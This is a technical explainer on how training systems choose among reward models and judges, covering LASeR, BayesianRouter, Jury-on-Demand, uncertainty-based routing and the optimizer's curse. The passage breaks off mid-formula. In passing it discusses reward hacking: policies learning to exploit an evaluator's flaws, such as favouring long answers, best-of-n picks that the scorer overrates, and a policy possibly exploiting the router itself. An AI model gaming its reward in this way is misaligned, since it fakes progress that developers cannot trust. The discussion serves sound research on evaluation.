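# Selection bias when an agent picks which evaluator to trust

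## What does it mean to choose an evaluator for each item?

Developers of AI language models cannot have a person grade every response, so they use other models for most of the grading. An evaluator is anything that scores or ranks responses in place of the true standard, which may be a correct answer or a person's considered opinion. Different evaluators make different mistakes, so some training systems keep several and pick one for each prompt, usually the one with the best record so far. This introduces selection bias because a good record is partly luck, so picking the best record favors lucky evaluators as well as skilled ones.

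Suppose such a system receives a maths question and a request for a short story. Correctness matters most for the maths question, and creativity for the story. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) gave a system of this kind four evaluators to choose from, each built on a language model of about seven billion parameters: Zephyr, Qwen, Eurus and OLMo. On prompts from real chatbot users, the system used Qwen for roughly half of the maths prompts. On creative prompts, it used OLMo and Eurus about 20% more often than Qwen. A public benchmark that the system had no access to is consistent with these choices. On that benchmark, Qwen scores 15 to 20 points higher than Eurus and OLMo on reasoning and nearly 40 points lower on chat.

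So the choices look sensible overall, but we still don't know whether Qwen was the right choice for this maths question or how far to trust its score. The router is the rule or model that assigns an evaluator to each item. An item is a prompt, with or without its candidate responses.

### Evaluators and the use of their scores

The most common evaluator in training is the reward model, which outputs a numerical score for each response. Developers train it on preference data, meaning pairs of responses to the same prompt in which a person or an automatic check has marked the better one. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response A beats response B is 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)). Another evaluator is the judge, a language model that developers prompt or train to grade or compare responses. Unit tests and answer checkers are evaluators too.

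*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models, judges and older evaluation metrics do much the same job under different names, and that researchers in these fields seldom cite each other. It also gives an example in which the more accurate evaluator depends on the language pair. CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, picked the better of two hard-to-separate English-to-Chinese translations 86% of the time, against 80% for the far larger GPT-4o. From German into English, GPT-4o did better, with 71% against CometKiwi's 59%.

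The policy is the model whose responses are scored. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n responses, the evaluator scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that this needs no extra training and works with almost any model, but that the top-scoring response may be a bad choice if the reward model is flawed.

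Reinforcement learning goes further and adjusts the policy itself to make high-scoring responses more likely, normally with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a simpler method, DPO, which takes pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, measured against a frozen reference model. Nguyen and colleagues used DPO for most of their experiments. The policy wrote 30 responses per prompt, the chosen evaluator scored them, and the system drew ten preference pairs from the scored responses. In this setup, an evaluator's error affects the policy only if it reverses the order of the two responses in a pair.

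### Why not run all of them?

One reason to choose an evaluator for each item is that no single evaluator is best at every kind of task. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models and judges on picking the one good response out of four. A Skywork reward model had the highest average score, 84.1, but it scored 77.6 on maths, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 89.8. A different judge beat the Skywork model by 2.6 points on factuality.

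The pattern holds in smaller pools. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) compared four small reward models on pairs from the same benchmark. The best model on maths scored 90% on maths and 78% on factuality, while the best on factuality scored 81% on maths and 84% on factuality. These scores are somewhat inflated because Wu and Lu kept only pairs that at least one of the four models got right, but that filter does not explain why the best model differs between the two subjects. In other cases, the differences are much smaller. On *RMGAP*, a benchmark of varied user preferences (Zhou and Li, 2026), one reward model beats a prompted Qwen model by 3.6 points on writing and loses to it by 1.4 on reasoning. A router working from a modest number of labels could easily get the reasoning comparison wrong.

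Choosing one evaluator per item also saves computation. Running a pool of K evaluators takes K calls per item, while a router makes one call plus a small computation to choose the evaluator. Nguyen and colleagues found that training on the averaged scores of all four reward models took about twice as long as training with their router.

Evaluators can also give conflicting scores. In the same study, Qwen's preferences on a test of general knowledge agreed with those of the other three models to varying degrees, with a score of 0.77 for Zephyr but only 0.43 for OLMo, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging a good evaluator's scores with those of one that is poor at the task can make the verdict worse.

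In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent picked one of 50 leading reward models for each of about 400 benchmark items. The best single reward model passed 87.2% of the items, the agent's picks passed 90.4%, and the best possible picks would have passed 93.5%. Averaging all 50 models passed only 51.5%, but this is probably a poor guide to averaging in general, since raw scores from different models need not share a scale, and averaging just the top two passed 87.4%. The agent's gain over the best single model was about 13 items. Choosing well can help, but luck in a small validation set can produce margins of this size.

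### Notation

A few symbols make it possible to say exactly what can go wrong.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | the item, and a response to it |
| r(x, y) | the true quality of the response |
| j = 1, …, K | the evaluators in the pool |
| s_j(x, y) | the score evaluator j gives |
| b_j(x, y) | the error in that score, so that s_j = r + b_j |
| q_j(x) | true reliability: how often evaluator j would be right on items like x, given unlimited labels |
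| v_j(x) | measured reliability: the router's estimate of q_j(x) |
| J(x) | the chosen evaluator, the j with the largest v_j(x) |

The equation s_j = r + b_j is true by definition, since b_j is the score s_j minus the true value r. Any assumptions are about how b_j behaves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) starts from the simplest case, in which the error is random noise unrelated to quality. Real evaluators also have systematic errors, such as scoring long answers too highly.

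An evaluator's true reliability depends on what counts as "right", and that definition should match how the evaluator will be used. The strongest of the reward models that Zhou and Li discuss in detail picked the better of two responses 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When it had to rank the best of four responses first, it succeeded 49% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on pairs is therefore the wrong measure of reliability for a router that will use the evaluator for best-of-n selection.

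Measured reliability comes from a validation signal, the evidence the router uses to rank evaluators. The clearest signal is agreement with human labels. Nguyen and colleagues had no such labels during training and used the policy's training loss instead, rewarding evaluators whose preferences the policy learned to reproduce with confidence. A loss must be converted into a predicted success rate before it can be compared with q_j(x).

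### An overrated evaluator and an inflated score

The selection gap is the chosen evaluator's measured reliability minus its true reliability, v_J(x) − q_J(x), and concerns that evaluator's record. Reward inflation concerns a single response. It is the score the chosen evaluator gives the system's final response minus that response's true quality, s_J(x, y) − r(x, y). The two quantities have different units, and either can occur without the other.

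A selection gap can exist without reward inflation. Suppose all four reward models rank maths answers correctly 75% of the time, and a developer tests each on 100 labelled questions. By luck, they get 71, 74, 76 and 80 right. The router picks the last one and estimates its accuracy at 80%, so the selection gap is five percentage points. The policy then writes a single answer, and the chosen model scores it. If that model's scores are too high as often and by as much as they are too low, reward inflation is zero on average, even though the router overestimates the model's accuracy.

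In the reverse case, an evaluator might score every response two points too high but still rank the responses perfectly. Every test would confirm the ranking, and the selection gap would be zero. The inflation is harmless in best-of-n because it doesn't change the order of the responses.

Best-of-2 can return the worse answer when the evaluator's errors differ between answers. Suppose answer A has a true quality of 7 and a score of 7, while answer B has a true quality of 5 and a score of 8. Best-of-2 returns B, so reward inflation is three points and the user loses two points of quality. This can happen without a router choosing between evaluators, even if the developer knows the evaluator's reliability exactly.

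Inflation is also undefined until score and quality are on the same scale. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves a reward model's preferences unchanged, so preference data cannot determine the zero point. An 8 from Qwen need not mean the same thing as an 8 from OLMo. One remedy is to subtract the average score of ordinary responses to the same prompt. Some training methods already do this. Feng and colleagues, for example, use a version of reinforcement learning that subtracts the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt, then divides by the spread of those scores. Subtracting the average removes a constant two-point bonus but leaves errors that differ between responses.

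An evaluator's reliability therefore only partly indicates how much harm it can do. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) treats validity as a property of the judge together with the rule that uses its score, and varies the rule while holding the judge fixed. The same overrated evaluator might do little harm when its score is one of several pieces of evidence, but much more when the top score alone decides the outcome.

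### Three choices that can each add bias

Only the choice of evaluator is specific to routing. Because J(x) has the highest measured reliability in the pool, its reliability estimate is more likely than the others to be too high by chance. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse.

Choosing a response by its score is similar to choosing an evaluator for each item, except that the choice is among responses instead of evaluators. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied this in models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. As the number of candidate actions grew, the top-scoring candidate was more often one that the scoring model had overestimated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the equivalent effect in text the winner's curse.

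Choosing by score can still be worth doing. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), two judges picked the best of 4 to 40 responses, and a separate, larger model graded the winners. The picks beat a single response in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 with 40. The larger model is only a stand-in for true quality, but the result suggests that an inflated score doesn't always mean a bad response, because quality can rise even when the score overstates the rise. Inflation becomes overoptimization when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

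Lastly, the researcher chooses which result to report. When Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, they reported the best intermediate checkpoint over a range of settings. Each reported figure is therefore a maximum, and it is probably a little high if they used the same test scores to choose the checkpoint and to report its performance. The direction of the bias depends on which method benefits from the choice. Wu and Lu tried three settings of a method competing with their own and reported its best result, which if anything favours the competing method.

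The error can be large outside language models. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a study of refugee matching in which standard methods estimated large, stable gains that were entirely spurious, even though the models had passed the usual checks.

A safeguard against one of these biases may not prevent the others. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) divides its labelled items into three parts: one to fit the method, one to choose which judges to call, and one used only for the final figures. This gives a fair estimate of how well the chosen judges do on similar items. It would not stop a policy's highest-scoring response from being the one its judge overrates most. Independent grading of the final responses would expose that problem, but would not show whether the router or the best-of-n step had caused it.

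The question is how much a router overestimates the reliability of the evaluators it picks, and when that error makes scores overstate a policy's actual improvement. No published experiment appears to have measured the full process in a single system, from a lucky validation result to a policy that improves less than its scores suggest. The answer has to come from statistical theory, experiments on related kinds of selection, and the few measurements of routers.

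## How do existing systems make the choice?

How large a router's errors about an evaluator can be depends on the evidence it uses to rank evaluators. Four published systems use quite different evidence. LASeR and BayesianRouter each pick a reward model during policy training. Jury-on-Demand picks a panel of judges to grade finished text. Uncertainty-based routing uses one reward model that takes little compute, and sends a comparison to a stronger judge when the reward model's uncertainty is high.

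| System | What it picks | How often | Validation signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASeR | one of four reward models | for every batch of 16 prompts | the policy's training loss |
| BayesianRouter | one of four reward models | for every pair of responses | agreement with labels, then the policy's training loss |
| Jury-on-Demand | several of ten judges, with weights | for every text | agreement with human scores |
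| Uncertainty-based routing | a reward model or a strong judge | for every pair of responses | the reward model's own uncertainty |

### Routing by training loss

Nguyen and colleagues' LASeR system treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name refers to a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In LASeR, each reward model corresponds to a slot machine. The bandit algorithm, LinUCB, also uses the prompts, so its estimate for a reward model can differ between maths and poetry.

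At each training step, the policy turns the 16 prompts of a batch into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. The router averages them into one vector, c. For every reward model j it then computes

c·θ_j + α√(cᵀA_j⁻¹c)

and picks the reward model with the highest total. The first term is the payoff that the router predicts for model j on prompts like these, using weights θ_j learned from earlier batches. The second term is a bonus for reward models that the router has seldom tried on similar prompts. The matrix A_j keeps track of the prompts that model j has handled, and α sets the size of the bonus.

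The chosen reward model scores the policy's responses, the system builds preference pairs from the scores, and the policy trains on those pairs. The router uses the negative of the training loss as the payoff and updates its estimate for the chosen model only. Payoffs in the top fifth of the history count as 1, those in the bottom fifth count as 0, and the rest get values in between.

This procedure offers some protection against luck. If a reward model has a lucky first batch, the router picks it again, and the further batches tend to pull its estimate back down. After an unlucky first batch, the estimate has fewer chances to recover, although the model's bonus stays large while the router rarely picks it.

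Nguyen and colleagues take a low loss as a sign that the reward model gave consistent and informative rankings. Because this signal needs no labels, it works for both maths and creative writing. But the router then estimates how well the policy fits an evaluator's preferences, not how often the evaluator is right.

Choosing one reward model per batch is also coarser than choosing one per prompt. Nguyen and colleagues tried batches of a single prompt and got similar results but used much more compute. For chat prompts, they filled each batch from one category, such as coding or creative writing, so that one reward model could suit the whole batch.

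### Routing by labelled examples

When Wu and Lu ran LinUCB themselves, it often settled on a single reward model after a few batches. They also objected that LASeR starts with no information about its reward models and wastes early training learning about them. Their own system, BayesianRouter, learns from labelled data first.

Wu and Lu ran four reward models on 50,402 preference pairs with known labels and recorded which models agreed with each label. In their router, a small language model (135 million parameters) reads the prompt with each of the two responses and produces one vector for the pair. The router also learns a vector for each reward model, and the product of the two vectors is that model's ability score on that pair. The router learns these scores only from pairs that one reward model got right and another got wrong, because the other pairs don't show which model is better.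 A second training task uses all the pairs to teach the router to predict separately whether each reward model will be right.

The second stage starts from the learned vectors and runs during the policy's training. For each reward model, the router now keeps a probability distribution over possible vectors instead of one best guess. When a new pair arrives, the router draws a vector at random from each distribution, computes the four scores and picks the reward model with the highest score. This method, Thompson sampling, continues to try uncertain options because a reward model with a wide distribution will sometimes get a high score. The router then updates the chosen model's distribution using the negative DPO loss on that pair, measured against the average loss of the batch.

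Jury-on-Demand relies on labels throughout. Li, Wang and colleagues built it at the bank Wells Fargo to grade text, not to train a policy (*Who Judges the Judge?*, 2025). Its ten judges range from a three-billion-parameter Llama model to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They score summaries, and answers written from retrieved documents, on groundedness (whether the source supports the text), relevance and completeness. For the answers, the relevance score rates the retrieved passages rather than the answer itself.

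For each judge and each criterion, Li and colleagues trained a set of decision trees to predict the probability that the judge's score will be close enough to a human's. The trees use measurable features of the text, including length, readability and topic. For each new text, the system takes the K judges with the highest predicted probabilities, r_1 to r_K, and averages their scores with weights r_i / (r_1 + … + r_K). Li and colleagues chose K and the threshold for "close enough" on validation data separate from the test data.

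The trees do detect real weaknesses in the judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash tends to give full marks to long answers that contain unsupported claims. For example, it passed an answer about the flag of Botswana that mentioned the Okavango Delta, although the source passages did not. The system put this judge on the jury least often when answers were long.

Of the four systems, Jury-on-Demand comes closest to providing the measured reliability v_j(x) defined earlier, since r_i is a probability that judge i will be right. Comparing the average r_i of the selected judges with how often they were right on the test data would give the selection gap directly. Li and colleagues instead report the chance that the trees give a higher probability to a case the judge got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5, and the trees reached 0.61 to 0.78 across the ten judges on two of the tasks. These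 scores are modest, and they depend only on the order of the predictions, so trees that overstated every judge's reliability by ten points would score the same.

### Routing by uncertainty

The remaining design chooses an evaluator by how unfamiliar the input is, rather than by comparing track records. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 6,766 labelled pairs of responses. The model takes two responses together and estimates how much better one is than the other. Its last layer also measures how far the pair lies from its training data. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the system uses the judgment of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, instead of the reward model's estimate.

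Xu and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about an unfamiliar pair of responses from uncertainty that arises when people disagree about which response is better. A stronger judge can do little about human disagreement but may well help with an unfamiliar pair, so their system calls the judge only when a pair is unfamiliar.

The router doesn't choose evaluators by their past records, so it can't favor one whose record was good by luck. Instead, it assumes that the judge is better than the reward model on inputs unfamiliar to the reward model. On RewardBench, the judge is more accurate overall (92.3% against 87.3%), but it is no better on the chat portion (95.5% against 95.8%).

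The uncertainty signal helps predict where the reward model fails. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark that tests whether an evaluator notices small errors despite a misleading style, the reward model alone scored 68.0%. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the judge raised this to 81.9%, while sending the same number at random raised it to 77.1%. Using the judge for every pair gave 88.1%. On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of pairs to the judge gave 91.6%, less than a point below the judge alone, and took 55% as long. The combined system scored 98.3% on chat, higher than either evaluator alone.

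### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar items

Wu and Lu tested the first stage of BayesianRouter, the part that learns from labels, on two sets of labelled pairs. One came from the same source as much of the router's training data, and the other was RewardBench 2. On the first set, the reward models the router chose gave the right label 90.31% of the time, compared with 81.43% for the best single model and 83.17% for a majority vote of all four. On RewardBench 2, the router scored 87.92% and the best single model 87.65%, a difference of about eight pairs out of 2,939.

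Both test sets include only pairs that at least one of the four models gets right, so a perfect router would score 100%. BayesianRouter closed almost half of the gap between the best single model and a perfect router on the familiar pairs, but about 2% of it on RewardBench 2.

The router's choices on RewardBench 2 were weak in some subjects. It scored 86.8% on maths, where one of its four reward models scored 90.1%. On following precise instructions it scored 65.6%, below three of the four reward models and slightly below picking at random.

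The shrinking gain shows distribution shift, meaning that what the router learned from one collection of prompts applied less well to another. Selection bias, by contrast, arises even when new items come from the same source as the validation items. It shrinks as the developer collects more labels from that source, whereas distribution shift can persist however many there are. Wu and Lu's figures also don't measure a selection gap, because they include the chosen models' actual accuracy but not the accuracy the router expected.

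Jury-on-Demand shows a similar mix of clear gains and ties. Li and colleagues measured agreement with human scores by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For the groundedness of answers, the jury reached 0.68, against 0.65 for the best fixed panel and 0.63 for the best single judge. For the groundedness of summaries, it reached 0.54, against 0.55 to 0.56 for the fixed panels and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone. The paper's tables contradict its statement that the jury had the highest average on all six tasks.

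The largest gain was on the completeness of answers, 0.50 against 0.38 for the simple average of all ten judges. Li and colleagues made the incomplete answers by deleting sentences from reference answers. The trees use the length of each text as an input, so they may have learned to detect shortened answers and pick judges that give low scores. That would work less well on answers that are incomplete in more natural ways.

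Li and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times and give standard deviations, which is better practice than in most of this literature. But the ten runs split the same data differently, so they are not independent tests. In two further experiments, they left one data source out of training and tested on it. The jury scored highest on all three sources for the relevance of retrieved passages, and on three of four sources for the groundedness of summaries. On the fourth it scored 0.63, against 0.68 for a simple average of the judges.

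### What does a low training loss reward?

A policy in training generates unlabelled responses, so a developer can't check whether the router is choosing well. To get around this, Wu and Lu gave each method the 2,939 labelled pairs from RewardBench 2 as if a policy had just generated them, trained the policy on the resulting verdicts, and counted how many verdicts were right.

| How the verdict was reached | Correct verdicts |
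|---|---|
| Randomly chosen reward model | 84.48% |
| LASeR | 85.54% |
| Majority vote of all four | 85.64% |
| BayesianRouter, training loss only | 85.68% |
| Best single reward model | 87.65% |
| BayesianRouter, labels only | 87.92% |
| BayesianRouter, labels and training loss | 88.23% |

The router did slightly better than random selection when it used training loss alone, but it got about 58 more pairs wrong than the best single model. When training loss was added to what the router had already learned from labels, it got nine more pairs right. Wu and Lu identified the best single model after seeing the results, which a developer could not do in advance, but the loss-based routers failed to identify it even over the whole replay.

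One possible reason is that an evaluator can get a low loss partly by agreeing with what the policy already prefers. This is an inference from the loss formula, and neither team measured it. For a pair of responses A and B, let m be the policy's current lean towards A, which is how far training has raised A's log-probability relative to B's, multiplied by the DPO constant β. If the evaluator prefers A, the DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). If it prefers B, the loss is log(1 + e^m). With m = 1, these are 0.31 and 1.31, so the evaluator that agrees with the policy gets the lower loss, whether or not the policy is right. In its reasoning experiments, LASeR adds a second loss term that pushes in the same direction, because it is lower when the policy already gives the preferred response a high probability.

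Agreement with the policy can still be a useful signal. Suppose the policy favors the better response on 70% of pairs, and an evaluator with accuracy q makes errors unrelated to the policy's. The two then agree on a fraction 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q of pairs. More accurate evaluators agree with the policy more often, so the loss tends to rank evaluators correctly. But the signal is weak, because a ten-point difference in accuracy produces only a four-point difference in agreement.

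The ranking fails when an evaluator shares the policy's mistakes. In the same example, an evaluator that is right 80% of the time with unrelated errors agrees with the policy on 62% of pairs. An evaluator that mirrors the policy is right only 70% of the time but agrees on every pair, so it gets the lower loss. Nguyen and colleagues similarly warn that the router could spuriously favour a reward model built on the same language model as the policy, since language models tend to prefer their own output.

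The experimental evidence on this is mixed. Wu and Lu tried another payoff, in which the router queried all four reward models about each pair and earned 1 if the chosen model's loss was no higher than the average of the four. Because each pair has only two possible verdicts, and therefore two possible losses, the reasoning above implies that this payoff rewards siding with the policy. It produced 87.72% correct verdicts, two points better than the ordinary loss signal and level with the best single model. In that replay, the policy's lean therefore helped identify the correct verdict. Much of the weakness of the ordinary signal probably came from comparing losses across pairs of different difficulty.

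Nguyen and colleagues also report results that favour training loss. On school maths problems, the two reward models that earned the highest payoffs, Qwen and Zephyr, also produced the best maths policies when used alone. A router that had learned from training loss on chat prompts then chose reward models for labelled pairs from RewardBench, and its choices were right more often than any single model. The RewardBench result conflicts with the replay, in which LASeR did worse than the best single model, but the two tests used different reward models and pairs.

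Nguyen and colleagues then replaced training loss with a payoff based on whether the preferred response was correct and the rejected one wrong, according to known answers. Average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 76.32% to 73.87%. This counts against the idea that the loss misleads the router, since a payoff tied to correctness should then have helped. But the payoff is zero whenever both responses are right or both are wrong, so it may carry too little information. The router also did worse with this payoff than random selection of reward models did, which is hard to explain if it was learning anything useful from the payoff.

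### Results for the trained policies

Nguyen and colleagues argue that no developer can know in advance which reward model suits a given task, partly because leaderboards contain mislabelled examples. Like Wu and Lu, they also argue that a policy trained for a long time against one reward model learns to exploit that model's particular flaws, and that spreading the training over several models reduces dependence on any one of them.

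Nguyen and colleagues' main evidence is that routing produces better policies. They trained Llama-3-8B and tested it on StrategyQA (commonsense questions), GSM8K (school maths) and MMLU (general knowledge).

| Source of the training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| LASeR | 76.32 |
| Pairs on which the four reward models agree most | 75.41 |
| Qwen alone, the best single model in hindsight | 75.13 |
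| Reward models taking turns | 74.95 |
| Zephyr alone, the leaderboard's top model | 74.87 |
| Randomly chosen reward model | 74.74 |
| Classifier trained on labelled pairs | 74.60 |
| All four, with weights adjusted during training | 74.05 |
| Average of all four scores | 73.65 |

The study calls Zephyr the "best" reward model because it led the leaderboard. LASeR beats Zephyr by 1.45 points and Qwen by 1.19. It also beats all three ensembles, which run every reward model and combine the results, though its lead over the agreement method is under a point.

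All these figures come from single training runs. Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the methods five times, and the averages barely changed: 76.4 for LASeR, 75.3 for the agreement method and 74.8 for Zephyr. The standard deviations on each test were at most 0.27 points for LASeR and 0.44 for the agreement method, so LASeR's lead over Zephyr is not due to chance in a single run. On MMLU, LASeR led the agreement method by only 0.25 points, which is within the variation between runs.

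The repeated runs do not remove the chance variation that comes from which questions are in the test set. StrategyQA's test set has 556 questions, so LASeR's 1.6-point lead over Zephyr there is about nine questions. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the random router or the classifier, and the differences among 74.60, 74.74 and 74.87 are too small to rank those methods.

The classifier is the closest of these methods to picking the evaluator with the best validation record. For each labelled pair in RewardBench, Nguyen and colleagues took the reward models that ranked the two responses correctly and marked the one with the widest score gap as the winner. They trained the classifier to predict the winner from the prompt. It did no better than random choice. Selection bias might have contributed, because each winner was chosen on a single example, where a wide gap can be luck. But the reward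 models' scores may not be on the same scale, and the prompts in RewardBench differ from those in the three tests, so the result doesn't show which of these causes mattered.

In LASeR's tests, matching reward models to particular prompts seems to have added little. Nguyen and colleagues replaced LinUCB with Exp3, a bandit algorithm that ignores the prompts and learns only which reward models work best overall. It averaged 76.4, the same as LinUCB. Using a variety of reward models may account for some of LASeR's gain, because even random selection beat the four single-model policies' average of 73.62.

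LASeR's advantage was larger on chat prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, its policy won 56% of comparisons against the policy trained with Zephyr, 73% against averaged scores and 78% against random selection. The results were less consistent when the router was used only for best-of-n selection among finished responses, not to train the policy. With Llama-3-8B, LASeR scored 2.4 points higher than Zephyr on questions about a single document. With Mistral-7B, LASeR scored within 0.4 points of Zephyr on all four tasks and was behind on two.

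BayesianRouter also produced better policies than its competitors in Wu and Lu's tests. It scored 75.66 on GSM8K and 57.39 on MMLU, while the best single model for each test scored 74.53 and 57.03. It also led on three chat benchmarks. On all five tests, it beat majority voting and an ensemble method that gives less weight to pairs on which the reward models disagree. Wu and Lu report no repeated runs or error bars. The MMLU lead is about ten questions out of 2,809, and the 2.5-point lead on one chat benchmark could come from two of its 80 prompts.

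In the same tests, the two routers that relied on training loss alone, LASeR and BayesianRouter without its labelled data, did worse than the best single model on all five benchmarks. The LASeR result disagrees with Nguyen and colleagues' findings. However, the comparison used different reward models, and the policy made one pass through the training data where Nguyen and colleagues used ten iterations, so a router starting from nothing had less time to learn. The researchers who ran the comparison were also proposing a competing method, so they had less reason to tune LASeR carefully.

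Xu and colleagues found that uncertainty-based routing improved the trained policy less than it improved labelling accuracy. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, the policy scored 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training with the reward model alone. Sending the most uncertain 18% of pairs to the judge raised this to 29.8%, and sending a similar number at random gave 28.5%. However, sending about 6% of pairs at random gave 26.5%, lower than without the judge. A better judge should not make the policy worse, so single runs may well vary by a point or more. Mixing the two evaluators may also have done some harm, because the system treats every clear verdict from the judge as almost certain, while the reward model's verdicts vary in strength.

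The claim that routing reduces dependence on one model's flaws has less direct support. When Nguyen and colleagues added random noise to the reward models' scores, LASeR's accuracy fell by 0.55 points, compared with 1.6 points when the reward models took turns. When they added evaluation metrics known to be poor, the losses were 0.13 and 2.15 points, respectively. So the router can avoid plainly unhelpful evaluators. Random noise is a mild test, though, because it gives the policy nothing consistent to exploit, unlike a steady preference for long answers. The experiments also measure the policy's final accuracy, not how far the scores overstated it. They don't establish whether a policy could learn to exploit the router itself.

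Routing also can't correct a flaw that every evaluator in the pool shares. Nguyen and colleagues state that LASeR needs at least one reward model that tracks human judgement on each item. If all four reward models overrate long answers, the policy will learn to write long answers whichever one the router picks.

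## Why is the option that looks best usually worse than it looks?

None of the teams behind these routers reported a selection gap, but statistical theory predicts its direction and, under simple assumptions, its size. People who always take the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate on average. This happens even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average zero over many repetitions. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this result in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and it applies to any choice among options of uncertain value, such as investment projects or medical treatments.

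### Why unbiased estimates don't prevent it

Suppose several options have true values μ_1, μ_2 and so on, and V_i is an unbiased estimate of μ_i. For a router, the options are the evaluators in its pool, μ_i is an evaluator's true reliability and V_i is its measured reliability. Let w be the winner, the option with the highest estimate, and b the option that is truly best. Random measurement error can change which option is w, but not which is b.

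The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, fits on one line:

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The expression on the left is the winner's disappointment, the amount by which its estimate exceeds its true value. Replacing μ_w with μ_b cannot make the expression larger, because no option has a higher true value than b. Replacing V_w with V_b cannot make it larger either, because no option has a higher estimate than w. This leaves the error in the estimate of b, which averages zero because b is a fixed option and its estimate is unbiased. The winner's disappointment therefore averages zero or more, and it averages more than zero if another option has any chance of getting a higher estimate than b.

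An unbiased estimate of an option's value is right on average over all repetitions, but the chooser doesn't pick that option in all of them. The chooser picks it more often when the estimate is too high. Underestimates still occur, but mostly when the chooser picks something else.

The proof requires unbiased estimates, but their errors don't have to be independent or follow any particular distribution. A router that ranks evaluators by training loss doesn't have unbiased estimates. It can overestimate the evaluator it picks through the selection effect described here, and it can also make a separate error in converting loss into accuracy.

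### How large is the disappointment?

Smith and Winkler give an example with three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the estimates are −0.6, 0.2 and 1.1, the chooser takes the third option, expects 1.1 and gets 0. Over many such sets, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. The chosen option is overrated seven times out of eight, because its estimate is below zero only when all three are.

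The disappointment grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the errors, and for three equal options it is 85% of that standard deviation. It also grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. Smith and Winkler give 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The same calculation gives about 2.25 for 50, the number of reward models in Feng and colleagues' pool.

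In the earlier example, four reward models all rank 75% of maths answers correctly. On a 100-question test, each model's measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.3 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the router will overrate its pick by about 1.03 standard deviations, or 4.5 points, on average, so the five-point gap in that example was ordinary luck. The average gap would fall to 2.2 points with 400 questions and 1.1 with 1,600.

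Equal options are an extreme case, because nothing but luck separates them. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with evenly spaced true values, keeping the standard deviation of the errors at 1. Their 2006 paper understated the resulting disappointment because of a mistake in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published new figures, including these:

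| Spacing between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The original paper gave a disappointment of 0.22 for a spacing of 1.0 and 0.05 for a spacing of 2.0, and Ben-Haim's lecture notes still reproduce those numbers. The corrected disappointment falls much more slowly as the options move apart. Even when the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time, the winner's estimate is too high by about half a standard deviation.

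### A wrong estimate and a wrong choice

Some of that disappointment comes from picking the wrong option. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two parts in a study of business experiments. They define regret as the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option picked, μ_b − μ_w. The winner's disappointment is then

V_w − μ_w = (V_w − μ_b) + (μ_b − μ_w)

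The first bracket compares the winner's estimate with the best value available, and the second is regret. A chooser who picks the best option has no regret, but will still be disappointed if they overestimated it.

This identity probably also explains the mistake in the 2006 paper. Smith and Winkler mention only an error in their simulation model, but the original figures closely match the first bracket alone. At a spacing of 2.0, the chooser picks a wrong option 8% of the time, and that option is nearly always worth 2 less than the best one, so average regret is about 0.16. Adding this regret to the original 0.05 gives the corrected 0.21.

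For a router, regret means using a less accurate evaluator than it could have. The rest of the gap is false confidence, which does harm only when someone relies on the accuracy figure, for example to decide how hard to train a policy against the evaluator's scores.

### Real differences and shared errors

A developer doesn't know the true values, but may have a rough idea of how much evaluators differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. They studied systems in which a language model proposes changes to its own instructions and keeps the version that scores best on a small test. The formula treats the true values as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the individual errors as independent normal draws with standard deviation e. Rearranged, it gives an average disappointment of

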